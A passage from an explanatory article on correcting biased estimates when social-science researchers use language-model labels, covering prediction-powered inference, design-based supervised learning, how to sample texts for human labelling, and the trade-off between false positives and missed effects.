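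For a regression, the researcher can correct the individual labels. If people label 500 of 10,000 texts at random, each of those texts represents 20. A text that people didn't label keeps the model's label, 1 for positive or 0 for negative. For a text they did label, the researcher adds 20 times the difference between the human label and the model's. If the model labeled a text positive and a person labeled it negative, the corrected label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19. That number makes no sense as a label for one text, but the corrected labels average 0.25 over all 10,000 texts, and a regression can use them as its outcome.

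Design-based supervised learning (Egami and colleagues, 2023) is a more refined version of this procedure. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) also corrects an estimate for the model's observed error. Ludwig and colleagues trace the idea to older work in econometrics and argue that researchers who estimate relationships from a model's labels must collect some human labels too. Free software exists for both methods, and Fang and colleagues list the packages dsl for R and ppi_py for Python. The dsl package can handle labels used as either an outcome or an explanatory variable.

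*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that the method can also work for simulated survey respondents. Real people have to answer some of the same questions so that the researcher can estimate the model's bias and subtract it. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated respondents can add to a small human sample but can't fully replace it.

### The price in missed effects

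A corrected estimate is only about as precise as a few hundred human labels allow. Suppose 27 percent of one group's texts are positive and 22 percent of another's, and people label 250 texts from each group. With these labels alone, a researcher would fail to find a significant difference about 75 percent of the time. Using them to correct the labels of a model that is wrong on 11 percent of texts would lower that to roughly 60 percent. With 5,000 perfect labels for each group, the researcher would almost never miss the difference.

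Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies on their hypotheses and found a trade-off between false positives and missed effects throughout. Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30 to 38 percent. A method that adjusts how much weight the model's labels get reduced false positives to about 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections of this kind raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with replacing labels.

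On average, the most effective remedy was to use 1,000 human labels without the model, which gave an overall risk of about 20 percent. The comparison probably favours human labels, because those 1,000 texts could make up as much as 70 percent of a dataset. The result from such a large share is likely to match the result from the full set of human labels, which was the standard. In a corpus of a million posts, 1,000 labels would cover only 0.1 percent.

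Ludwig and colleagues are more optimistic and report that adding corrected model labels often gives more precise estimates than human labels alone. Both findings can be right, since the gain depends on how accurate the model is on the task. For the legislators' tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the correction brought every chatbot's estimate close to the one from the full set of human labels. But when people labelled 10 percent of the tweets, the corrected estimates were less precise than those from those human labels alone, with confidence intervals 20 percent wider for the best chatbot and 84 percent wider for the worst.

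Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest combining the labels of several open models before correcting them. On the tweets, this gave intervals about as wide as those from the human labels alone, so it avoided the loss of precision but brought little gain. It also means the researcher doesn't have to guess which model is best. For a large corpus, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera prefer to train RoBERTa on a larger set of human labels and then correct its output.

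### Which texts people should label

The correction depends on how the researcher chooses the texts for people to label. Each text must have a known chance of selection, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that choosing the easiest or most recent ones breaks the method. The chances can differ between texts, which helps when the cases that matter are rare, as long as the researcher weights the texts accordingly.

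For the job postings, the serious errors were the remote jobs the model had missed, which were scattered among the many postings it had not flagged. Farahat therefore sampled both flagged and unflagged postings from each group of similar jobs. Even then, a single posting could represent 300 others, so one careless reading could noticeably change the estimate.

Farahat also recommends hiding the outcome from the people who label the texts. In a test on the same postings, the labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden. The difference was suggestive but not conclusive. But deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also deleted the reference to remote work in 6 to 12 percent of postings.

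The method treats the human labels as the truth, so errors in them carry over into the corrected estimate. Farahat cites a study of television advertising in which noisy human labels could pull the correction towards the wrong answer. It may therefore be better to have more careful annotators label fewer texts, even though the estimate would be less precise.

In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) propose a correction for studies that use the model's measure as the explanatory variable. It needs no new human labels. The researcher splits the original data into independent parts, builds a separate measure from each, and uses one measure as an instrument for another. The regression then relies, in effect, only on what the measures share, so errors that are unrelated between them drop out. Shared errors remain, and the overlap between chatbots' mistakes on the legislators'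 tweets suggests that they can be large.

Occupational exposure has no agreed human standard, and the models' errors may be related. Henseke and colleagues report the estimate from each of their nine models and add the disagreement between models to the margin of error. They acknowledge that this can't reveal a bias common to all nine.
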